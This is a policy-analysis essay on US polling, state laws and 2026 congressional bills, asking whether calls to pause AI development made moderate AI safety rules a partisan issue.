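### Republican support for rules did not fall

The Annenberg survey is much better suited to the question because it ran both before and after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre moratorium. Its first round ended on 20 March 2026, days before the bill, and its second began on 16 June. If the bill had made Republicans suspicious of AI regulation in general, then by the second round we would expect some of them to have stopped saying that the government had done too little.

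Instead, the share of Republicans who said so rose from 53% to 58%. The margin of error on this change is about 8 points, so the rise could be chance, but a fall of more than about 3 points is unlikely. The true margin is probably smaller, because 93% of the same people were surveyed again. The share of Democrats rose from 77% to 80%, so the gap narrowed slightly, from 24 points to 22.

The answers on data centres, the subject of the bill, are more striking. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12 points among Democrats and by 15 among Republicans, from 39% to 54%. Both changes are well outside their margins of error. Republican opposition grew during months when the best-known politician trying to stop data centres was a democratic socialist. In August Trump wrote that communities without data centres would end up "backwards and poor", but in a September poll by the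 University of Massachusetts Amherst, Republicans still rejected a data centre in their community by three to one (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*).

This is evidence against the simplest version of the backfire argument, in which Republicans turn against a policy because Sanders supports it. But many Republicans may never have heard of the bill, and Republican support for regulation might have risen faster without it. Opposing a nearby data centre is also different from wanting a national halt. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centres, against 69% of Democrats. That 26-point gap is one of the widest in the table, and the Reuters/Ipsos question is closer to a federal moratorium than Annenberg's is.

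Republicans and Democrats already differed widely on regulation before the bill. In Quinnipiac's survey, which ended on 23 March, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, a gap of 29 points. Much of the gap arises because more Republicans had no opinion (18%, against 6% of Democrats). The rest arises because more Republicans thought the government was doing enough (23%, against 6% of Democrats).

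In Annenberg's second round, only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said there was too much AI regulation. Most of the other Republicans who didn't want more said the amount was about right. It is therefore hard to attribute a Republican senator's vote against an audit bill to constituents who think AI companies already face too many rules.

The gap between the parties was even smaller, at 6 or 7 points, in polls where people ranked safety against innovation. But safety is an easy choice in those polls, because the questions mention no drawbacks and few people want to say they put innovation ahead of public safety. "Stricter regulation", the wording in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, is slightly harder to agree to, and the gap there was 19 points. None of these questions describes an actual bill with mandatory testing or audits, so they measure a general wish for rules rather than support for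 the particular moderate rules that a pause campaign might endanger.

### Trust in government follows the president

In 2024, with Biden in office, 70% of Republicans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54% of Democrats. In February 2026, with Trump in office, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said so. The gap had reversed, a swing of 29 points. The obvious explanation is that people trust a government more when their own party runs it. A campaign to pause AI could hardly have made Republicans more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI.

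A Democrat who says the government has done too little about AI is judging Trump as well as AI policy. The 22-point gap that Annenberg found on regulation might therefore shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. Views of Trump would also explain why the gap is much smaller in the Fox News and likely-voter questions, which didn't ask people to rate the government's performance.

Pew's figures on AI companies also changed, though less. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, doubt had risen to 65% among Democrats and fallen to 53% among Republicans. The Republican decline should concern anyone who wants Republican support for regulating those companies. Both sets of 2026 answers come from February, before either of the Sanders bills.

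Since 2021, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, a Pew analysis that a blog reposted under that title in 2026. By the June survey it describes, the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The open letter calling for a pause came out in the middle of this period and may have contributed to the change, but so may the arrival of a president who promotes AI.

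Republicans and Democrats differ much more over Trump's handling of AI policy than over AI safety. In the likely-voter poll, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said that safety should come before innovation, while 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of how Trump was handling AI policy. Questions about Trump can therefore overstate how partisan AI is as a subject.

But Republicans support Trump less on AI than they do overall. In the same poll, 77% of them approved of how he was doing his job, nearly twice as many as approved of his AI policy. On AI policy, 42% weren't sure and 18% disapproved. Asked whether Trump puts safety or innovation first, 28% of Republicans said safety and 42% said innovation. Many of them seem to want more attention to safety than they think he is giving it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said his administration was not taking the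 risks of AI seriously enough.

The experiments on party cues suggest that Republicans who learn Trump's view tend to move towards it. By mid-September, Republicans had either not heard his view or not adopted it. That could still change, especially among the 42% who are unsure. For now, the polls provide little evidence that Republican voters have accepted a party line against AI safety.

Trump's handling of AI is unpopular in other polls too, though the level of disapproval depends on the answer choices offered. In the University of Massachusetts poll, 57% of Americans rated his handling of it poorly, 7 points more than in March, and 23% approved. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved, according to the Associated Press story that Fortune published as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In the likely-voter poll, 52% disapproved, but 29% said they weren't sure.

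### Neither party owns the issue

Voters don't clearly prefer either party on AI, as we would expect them to if AI regulation had become partisan. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which the Republicans led on AI by 42% to 40%, also within the margin of error. Even that small lead is surprising, because the Democrats led on every other issue in the poll, including the economy and immigration.

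Both polls make the public look more partisan than it is, because they push people to choose. When AP-NORC asked about the same thing two weeks after the New York Times/Siena poll came out, 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job, while 23% picked the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In an earlier NBC News poll, conducted in March and described by The Washington Times (2026), 33% of voters called both parties inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them.

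Leicht fears that a pause will make AI a party issue. These figures suggest that it had not yet become one for most voters six months after the moratorium bill. They also give reason to take his fear seriously, because voters' existing opinions would do little to stop a party from claiming the issue, for or against regulation. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 points among those under 30, so any future divide over AI may follow age as much as party.

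### China divides people over slowing down more than over rules

Voters react differently to the fear of a Chinese lead depending on what they would have to give up to avoid it.

In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow a country like China to lead the world in AI. Of these voters, 43% said limited regulation, 33% said strict regulation, and the rest weren't sure. Republicans were no more willing than Democrats to accept limited regulation to compete with China. Among Republicans, 48% chose limited regulation as the bigger risk, compared with 42% of Democrats, though a six-point difference in a poll of this size could easily be chance.

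The September Politico poll found the public split over slowing down, which is a bigger sacrifice than accepting strict rules. The split is more surprising given that 63% of respondents in the same poll, in a result Goddard quotes, saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The two polls are six months apart and used different samples, so the questions may not explain all of the contrast. Still, it makes sense that people who would accept strict rules despite competition from China would hesitate to accept a slowdown, because a company can obey rules and keep racing.

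If that is right, the China argument works well against a pause but less well against moderate rules. Opponents of such rules would then gain from persuading Republicans that an audit bill is really a slowdown, and Leicht expects a pause campaign to make that easier. Judging by the Napolitan figures, persuading them would still not be simple, because the question already tied strict regulation to a Chinese lead and Republicans still leaned towards regulation.

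An international agreement would, at least on paper, address the worry about China by stopping both countries, but the parties also disagree about international cooperation. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while about six in ten Republicans preferred it to act on its own. This gap of roughly 20 points is more than three times the gap on protecting the public in the same poll. Most campaigners for a pause say it should be international, but this does not make it easier to win Republican support, because the obstacle becomes Republican dislike of treaties instead of Republican fears of China.

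In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority in AI policy, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with countries like China. Republicans put more weight on competition than Democrats did, but most people in both parties wanted human control.

### Why two-thirds support for a pause is probably too high

In 2023 YouGov told people about the technology leaders' letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked about a pause on "some kinds of AI development". People new to the subject learned that many experts were frightened and were asking for something modest. YouGov did not mention that other experts disagreed or that a pause might have drawbacks.

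Verasight's question also credited the idea to "some experts". It said the pause would last "until stronger regulations are in place", which gave people who only wanted stronger regulations a good reason to say yes, though they might prefer a testing law to a pause if the poll offered both. The 67% therefore includes an unknown number of people who would prefer moderate rules.

People who want AI to go slower face a similar problem when the only choices are to pause or not. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many of them would presumably support a "temporary pause" if a pollster suggested one, but be alarmed by a bill that shut down training for years. Support for a pause in the abstract is therefore weak evidence of support for the indefinite halt that PauseAI wants or the treaty that Scher and colleagues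 describe.

Poll questions that leave out the drawbacks of a pause probably also hide some of the gap between the parties. Republicans care more than Democrats about China and economic growth, so mentioning either should reduce support more among Republicans. Even if 65% of Republicans support a pause in a poll that mentions no drawbacks, their support could be much lower after a month of advertisements about China.

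Questions about strength of feeling are biased the other way, and make the parties look further apart. In September 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious, a gap of 24 points. That month's political fights probably don't explain the gap, because Quinnipiac had found nearly the same thing in March, when 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Adding those who were somewhat concerned brings the totals to 89% and 78%, and cuts the gap from 21 points to 11. Republicans mostly share the worry but feel it less strongly, which matters to politicians trying to judge who will turn out to vote over it.

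Few people in either party would name AI as the country's biggest issue. When Puck (2026) asked voters in April, 1% named AI as the biggest issue and 3% put it first or second. By July these figures were 2% and 4%, while 45% named the cost of living. The September warnings have probably raised the numbers for AI since then, but from a very low base.

People who rarely think about a subject tend to make up their minds as they answer, so they rely on the information in the question. Their answers are also less stable. Annenberg asked the same people about local data centres in March and June and found a correlation of 0.55 between their answers, where 1 would mean that everybody had kept the same position relative to everybody else. Some of the movement occurred because the general rise in opposition was uneven, but a good part of it must come from people who gave different answers without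 having thought much about either. Opinions on halting the training of frontier models are unlikely to be firmer, since people can't see that training happening where they live.

Weak opinions of this kind could support either side's argument. Campaigners can point out that Republican voters have no settled objection to a pause, and Leicht can reply that they might develop one after a few months of Trump attacking the idea. More immediately, a senator deciding how to vote this year may be able to safely ignore a position with 67% support, because in July 96% of voters put at least two other issues ahead of AI.

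## How AI rules divided legislators before a pause reached Congress

Democratic and Republican politicians disagreed about AI rules years before Sanders introduced the first pause bill in Congress in March 2026. Critics can't blame the pause campaign for divisions that predate it, so the clearest evidence comes from before March 2023, when the open letter made the demand for a pause widely known.

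### What divided state legislators from 2019 to 2022

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied state legislatures in those earlier years. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. They also examined the votes, hearings and debates behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

The legislators who replied mostly agreed that AI was a problem. About 65% thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But they disagreed about what to do. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, while 53% of Republicans preferred governments to monitor AI and offer incentives. The parties did not differ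 significantly on one moderate rule, requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45% of legislators who replied supported.

These numbers are rough. Fewer than 2% of the legislators replied, none of them from California or Texas, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points. The survey could also easily have missed a 15-point gap on questions where it found no significant difference.

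The laws themselves show more clearly what Republicans would accept.

| Law | What it did | How Republicans voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews | Broadly in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers who rely on AI alone to choose interviewees report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small block against |
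| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test for discrimination in their use of AI and report the results | Against, on a party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools while the state worked out rules | Divided |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can set the parties against each other, including how legislators define the problem and which policy tool they choose. Supporters of the Idaho bill first argued that the software could be racially biased. When that met resistance, they talked about transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. In Illinois, Republicans accepted a duty to notify applicants, but some later opposed a duty to report statistics, even though the law did not enforce it.

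Who takes part also matters. In the survey, Republicans gave much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies, but both parties were willing to hear from academics on specific questions about AI. The remaining trigger is the existing policy field a bill joins, such as insurance or criminal justice, because each field has its own allies and long-running disputes. Sponsors can sometimes choose a friendlier field, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

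Colorado is the best example because its legislature reacted so differently to two bills in consecutive years. The 2021 debate over the insurance bill was about racial discrimination. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the bill, while ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for large exemptions. No academics testified. Discrimination was only one of several concerns in the debate over the facial recognition bill, which covered schools as well as the police. Six academics supported that bill and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Even the police chiefs' association favoured pausing purchases. Some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

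In Colorado, a party-line fight over AI didn't stop Republicans from supporting a stricter AI law a year later. This is encouraging for people who want both a pause and moderate rules, because it is evidence against Leicht's fear that one divisive proposal will hurt the chances of others. In Illinois, the notification law passed easily but the next small step lost some Republican votes, which is less encouraging for people who, like Levin, prefer to proceed by small wins. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats saw a mild rule as a beginning and Republicans saw it as a way to avoid anything stronger.

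The study covers only laws that passed, so it leaves out bills that failed because of party conflict and probably makes agreement look easier than it was. The Colorado bills differed in all four respects, so nobody can tell which difference explains the Republican votes.

### What the four triggers imply for a pause

A pause addresses a problem defined in fairly nonpartisan terms. The fear that AI will escape human control is new and isn't tied to either party, much like the worry in Idaho about software nobody could inspect. Sanders's data-centre moratorium loses some of this advantage because it adds economic demands that Democrats and Republicans already argue about.

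The policy tool is the biggest obstacle, because most Republicans in the survey didn't want even formal regulation, and a pause goes much further. Colorado's pause restricted purchases by public agencies, so it is only a partial precedent for a pause on training, which would restrict what private companies can build.

The people involved could make the issue more or less partisan. Campaigners can call on respected scientists, but they face companies with far more lobbyists than Clearview had. Businesses that AI threatens might help recruit Republicans. A trade association of bail insurers was the central organiser of the Idaho bill, and its members stood to lose business if courts used the software to release more defendants before trial. But most of those who now fear AI are workers rather than businesses, and the unions that represent them are much closer to Democrats.

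Campaigners could present a pause as a matter of national security or foreign policy, but the polls on China and international cooperation suggest that neither approach would help them.

On balance, the triggers suggest that most Republican legislators would oppose a pause no matter who introduced it. They don't imply that an audit bill would lose support as a result, unless the same campaigners promoted it with the same arguments.

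### Local officials agreed more about harms than about rules

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT and the open letter appeared between the two surveys.

The share of Republican officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, and the share of Democrats rose from 75% to 84%. The Republican rise is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, but the difference between the two parties' changes was not statistically significant. The new demand for a pause clearly did not cause Republican support for regulation to collapse. It may have raised or lowered that support a little, but ChatGPT probably had a much larger effect, and the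 survey can't separate the two.

Republican and Democratic officials expected fairly similar harms from AI but differed more on whether government should regulate it. After adjusting for other characteristics, Hatz and colleagues found that Republicans were about 0.7 points less favourable to government regulation on a five-point scale. The largest significant party difference on any effect of AI was about half that, for physical health. The researchers found no significant difference for most effects, including surveillance, misinformation and war between great powers.

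This is evidence against the idea that Republicans will accept strict rules once they understand the danger. Many of the Republican officials already expected serious harm, yet they wanted less regulation than Democrats with similar expectations. But the survey didn't ask about human extinction, which might change more minds, and local officials have little to do with regulating frontier AI.

### Republicans made a moderate order a party issue

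President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its strictest part required companies to tell the government about plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. Biden imposed this without Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry to supply national defence.

Republicans objected to the use of this law almost immediately. "There's not a national emergency" on AI, Senator Mike Rounds said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). Twenty state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Department that the reporting rules had no legal basis. At a House subcommittee hearing in March 2024, titled *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the Republican chair, Nancy Mace, and the three witnesses who agreed with her warned that the rules would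 slow innovation, help China, expose trade secrets to hackers and let officials interfere with speech. One of those witnesses, Neil Chilson, also said that, as he understood it, no model was large enough to trigger the reporting rule when the order came out.

Critics at the hearing objected to mandatory reports and to the idea that developers should need permission to innovate. One of them, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that Biden's order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". That complaint would have been fairer if made about a pause, but nobody at the hearing mentioned a demand for one.

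*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) also touched on older disputes by listing "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" among the harms of irresponsible AI. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". In Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024), Thierer said that Biden's decision to act alone had "quickly politicized this issue" and stopped progress towards bipartisan legislation. Thierer opposed the order, so he had reason to blame it, but the timing fits. The same article cites an Ipsos poll in which over 70% of both parties' supporters backed many of the order's measures, so the division doesn't seem to have come from the public.

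Legislators were soon voting along strict party lines. At the end of July 2024, 20 months before the first pause bill, the Senate Commerce Committee voted 14 to 12 to block an amendment from Ted Cruz that would have rescinded the order (Communications Daily, 2024). The amendment was to an AI bill that the committee's Democratic chair had written with a Republican, and Cruz tried to tie that bill to Biden's agenda. Leicht fears that moderate rules will be tainted in a very similar way, though in this case the measure tainting them was itself moderate.

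Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (Trump, 2025) called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Fortune (2025) reported that Trump also told officials to review every policy adopted under Biden's order. He cited innovation and ideology as his reasons, not the threat of a pause.

The pause campaign might still have contributed indirectly. The open letter came out seven months before Biden's order and drew a lot of attention to the risks of frontier AI, which may have made the reporting rule more likely. If so, the campaign helped produce both a moderate rule and the Republican reaction against it. The record of the opposition doesn't show whether this happened, because people who attack a policy rarely explain what first put it on the agenda.

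### California and New York: Democrats against Democrats

The most prominent state fight divided Democrats. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, SB 1047. Republicans were generally less keen on it than Democrats, and KQED reported that it cleared one Assembly committee on a party-line vote. It then passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous accounts from the bill's supporters. But the politicians who did most to stop it were Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, two other members of Congress from Silicon Valley and, in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom.

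According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the development of models. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with large AI investments, said the bill would weaken America's lead in technology. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in a letter that the bill concentrated on hypothetical threats to humanity and neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

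At least one opponent of the bill brought up a pause. Jeremy Nixon, who founded a San Francisco hub for AI developers, told Gizmodo that the bill came from "a community that's very interested in pausing AI in general" and was part of a broader strategy to slow AI down. Others attacked the bill's supporters without mentioning a pause. Fortune (2024) reported that the investor Garry Tan replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of supporting groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work.

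Nixon's remark is direct evidence that opponents can use the demand for a pause against a moderate bill, but much weaker evidence that the tactic changed the result. The companies would have raised the same objections to cost and liability even if nobody had asked for a pause. The link to pause supporters may also have helped the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had both signed the 2023 open letter, endorsed SB 1047. The bill's supporters particularly valued Musk's endorsement because it undercut the claim that the bill was the work of meddling Democrats.

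In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) didn't mention a pause either. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The bill's supporters didn't believe these were his real reasons and suspected, without proof, that wealthy technology donors had influenced him. If they were right to distrust the letter, the lack of any mention of a pause is only weak evidence about whether calls for one affected his decision.

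After the veto of SB 1047, some of its supporters talked about joining forces with unions and other critics of technology to pass much broader legislation. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, warned that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause". He suggested splitting the bill into parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and seeking agreement on each.

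California did roughly what Ball suggested. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protected employees who raise concerns. Technology trade groups still opposed it, mainly because they wanted one national standard instead of separate state rules, but Anthropic endorsed it and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. This is probably the best example so far of moderation working. Campaigners can reply that SB 53 looked mild only because SB 1047 had come first. Both explanations may be right, but SB 1047 would also have let training continue, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of demanding a pause.

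New York followed a similar path with the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The bill made Alex Bores a target for the industry's election spending. Opponents said it would add to a patchwork of state laws and help China, but their case did not center on a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. In both states, companies and investors resisted the bills more than the Republican Party did.

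### Republicans split over overriding state laws

In 2025 the argument in Washington turned to pre-emption, the use of federal power to override state AI laws. Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. States that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI projects. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues note in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors, as well as state attorneys general and legislators from both parties. Many of the Republicans said states should be free to protect their own residents, especially children.

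The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed, because even Cruz voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. But the vote shows that two years of calls for a pause had not united Republicans against AI regulation, and Republican governors were defending their states' right to regulate AI.

In December 2025, Republican leaders failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a leaked draft of the order had already drawn opposition from across the political spectrum. It described Democrats as broadly in favour of more regulation and Republicans as divided between those who welcomed the support of technology billionaires and those who distrusted them.

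Supporters of the order argued that conflicting state laws would fragment the market and that America had to beat China. In *Trump signs executive order to override state AI regulations*, Cruz said whoever won the AI race would shape the technology's values, and he contrasted American free speech with Chinese surveillance. These arguments apply to a reporting law as much as to a pause.

The order's exemptions also suggest that a pause was not the White House's main worry. Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025) reports that Trump asked his advisers to draft a national law to replace state rules, but to exempt most state laws on data centres, as well as those on child safety and the states' own use of AI. A state law restricting the building of data centres was therefore less likely to be overridden than one requiring safety reports. If the White House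 had mainly wanted to prevent a pause, it would probably have protected the safety reports and overridden the limits on data centres.

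## What happened when pause bills reached Congress in 2026

At least some of the Republican resistance to AI rules in 2026 predated the first pause bill, the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in late March. About two weeks earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Republican-led states were failing to advance AI bills while the White House pressed for a national standard. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis wanted to restrict AI systems that use customers' names or likenesses without their consent, a far milder measure than a halt to construction. His proposals still made little progress in a state House run by his own party, whose Speaker preferred to leave AI to federal regulators.

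### Some Republicans still backed audits after the moratorium bill

The first reactions to the moratorium did not follow party lines. Democrats Mark Warner and John Fetterman denounced it within hours, while Republican Josh Hawley soon expressed sympathy with its sponsors' concerns, as Leicht noted.

If the bill had turned Republicans against moderate rules, fewer of them should have been willing to support such rules in the following months. An early test came in the House on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported the 269-page draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year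 preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft's most prominent opponents in Congress were Democrats. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Ted Lieu, who chairs the House Democratic Caucus, said it was "not something that would work" because it left out too many issues. He promised a rival framework by the end of the year (860 AM The Answer, *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*). Industry, labour and civil society groups also objected (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

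Sanders's bill might have encouraged Democrats to hold out for more, but they had a simpler reason to object to the new draft, which would override state AI laws. Two attempts in 2025 to override those laws without a meaningful federal standard to replace them had failed, and Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits a coalition that ranged from child-safety groups to Sanders and Bannon. The new draft did offer a federal standard, and the legal researcher Charlie Bullock thought it the best yet proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft harmful on balance because it overrode state laws so sweepingly.

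After collecting comments for seven weeks, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override and introduced the revised bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, lists the same three Republicans and three Democrats who had supported the draft. The bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

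These are almost exactly the rules that Leicht wants to protect. Four months after the moratorium bill, three House Republicans publicly supported mandatory audits. That is a small share of the more than 200 Republicans in the House, and others may have stayed away. But the Republicans most involved in writing AI law evidently did not think Sanders had made the subject too politically risky to take up.

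In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. According to Bullock, the AI debate shifted remarkably after the announcement, most noticeably among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity days before the House draft came out, but that the White House remained sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Because the moratorium bill and Mythos arrived within weeks of each other, nobody can tell from the list of sponsors whether the bill drove a few Republicans away from moderate rules while Mythos led a few others to support them.

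### The Senate testing bill ran into trouble in July

The most promising moderate bill of the year was one that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were working on. It would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Thune, the majority leader, decides which bills reach the floor. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which would have to approve the bill, and Klobuchar could bring Democratic votes.

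In July the three senators were close to proposing the testing bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted to make the bill stricter by requiring public disclosure of the risks from its systems. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions, and dropping that power would have weakened the bill. Both disputes were about how to enforce a testing law, and either could have arisen even if no one had proposed a pause.

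Congress also had little time. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted 33 working days left that year when both chambers would sit, and noted that long-standing disagreements between and within the parties remained unresolved. Trump had reportedly just met Republican senators about a much larger AI package that included a children's online safety bill.

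### September: the warnings and the replies

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that his warning had jolted lawmakers into paying attention. Gold's sources expected the Senate bill as early as the following week and thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

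LaCasse (2026) wrote in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. That can't be quite right, because the senators had almost agreed on a bill in July. The resignation more likely made an existing bill seem urgent.

Within days, by 14 September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) were also calling for the race to slow down, Basu reported. They wanted different things from government. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for national safety rules and preferred "meaningful action over policy perfection". Amodei wanted to pace development in democracies while slowing China down, and would accept a full pause only if it was verifiable and "truly global".

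Some of the richest companies in the country were now calling for a slowdown, as was Sanders, a democratic socialist. Most of the Republican reactions that month were replies to the companies, so they are hard to attribute to Sanders.

Trump, speaking in Ireland on 13 September, blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that laboratories worried about the pace could slow down without getting Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Sacks's allies among technology investors suspected the leading companies of trying to lock in rules that suited them. That suspicion applies to an audit law as much as to a pause, perhaps more, because big companies can afford auditors and small ones often can't.

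Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's argument and rejected an emergency moratorium but not regulation. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI labs. Campaigners hope for roughly this response, in which a politician refuses the bold demand but says he is open to something milder. But Johnson committed to nothing and warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand.

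Other Republicans moved towards regulation. Hawley was investigating what he called AI's "existential risk" and pressing, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, for a vote on their own AI bill. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said development had to slow, though he credited Amodei with convincing him. In *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*, Hale (2026) described Bannon and Sanders calling for more oversight in the same week.

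Thune's position mattered most because he was the most senior Republican in the Senate and could schedule a vote. On 14 September he said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Nine days later he called the threats real and said that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). By then Sanders had been publicising his plan to ban superintelligence for about three weeks, and this had not stopped Thune from endorsing rules for frontier AI.

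### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar published their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also stop development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

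The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception criterion may already cover chatbots that people use every day. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs, but an opponent could fairly ask which advanced systems would remain legal.

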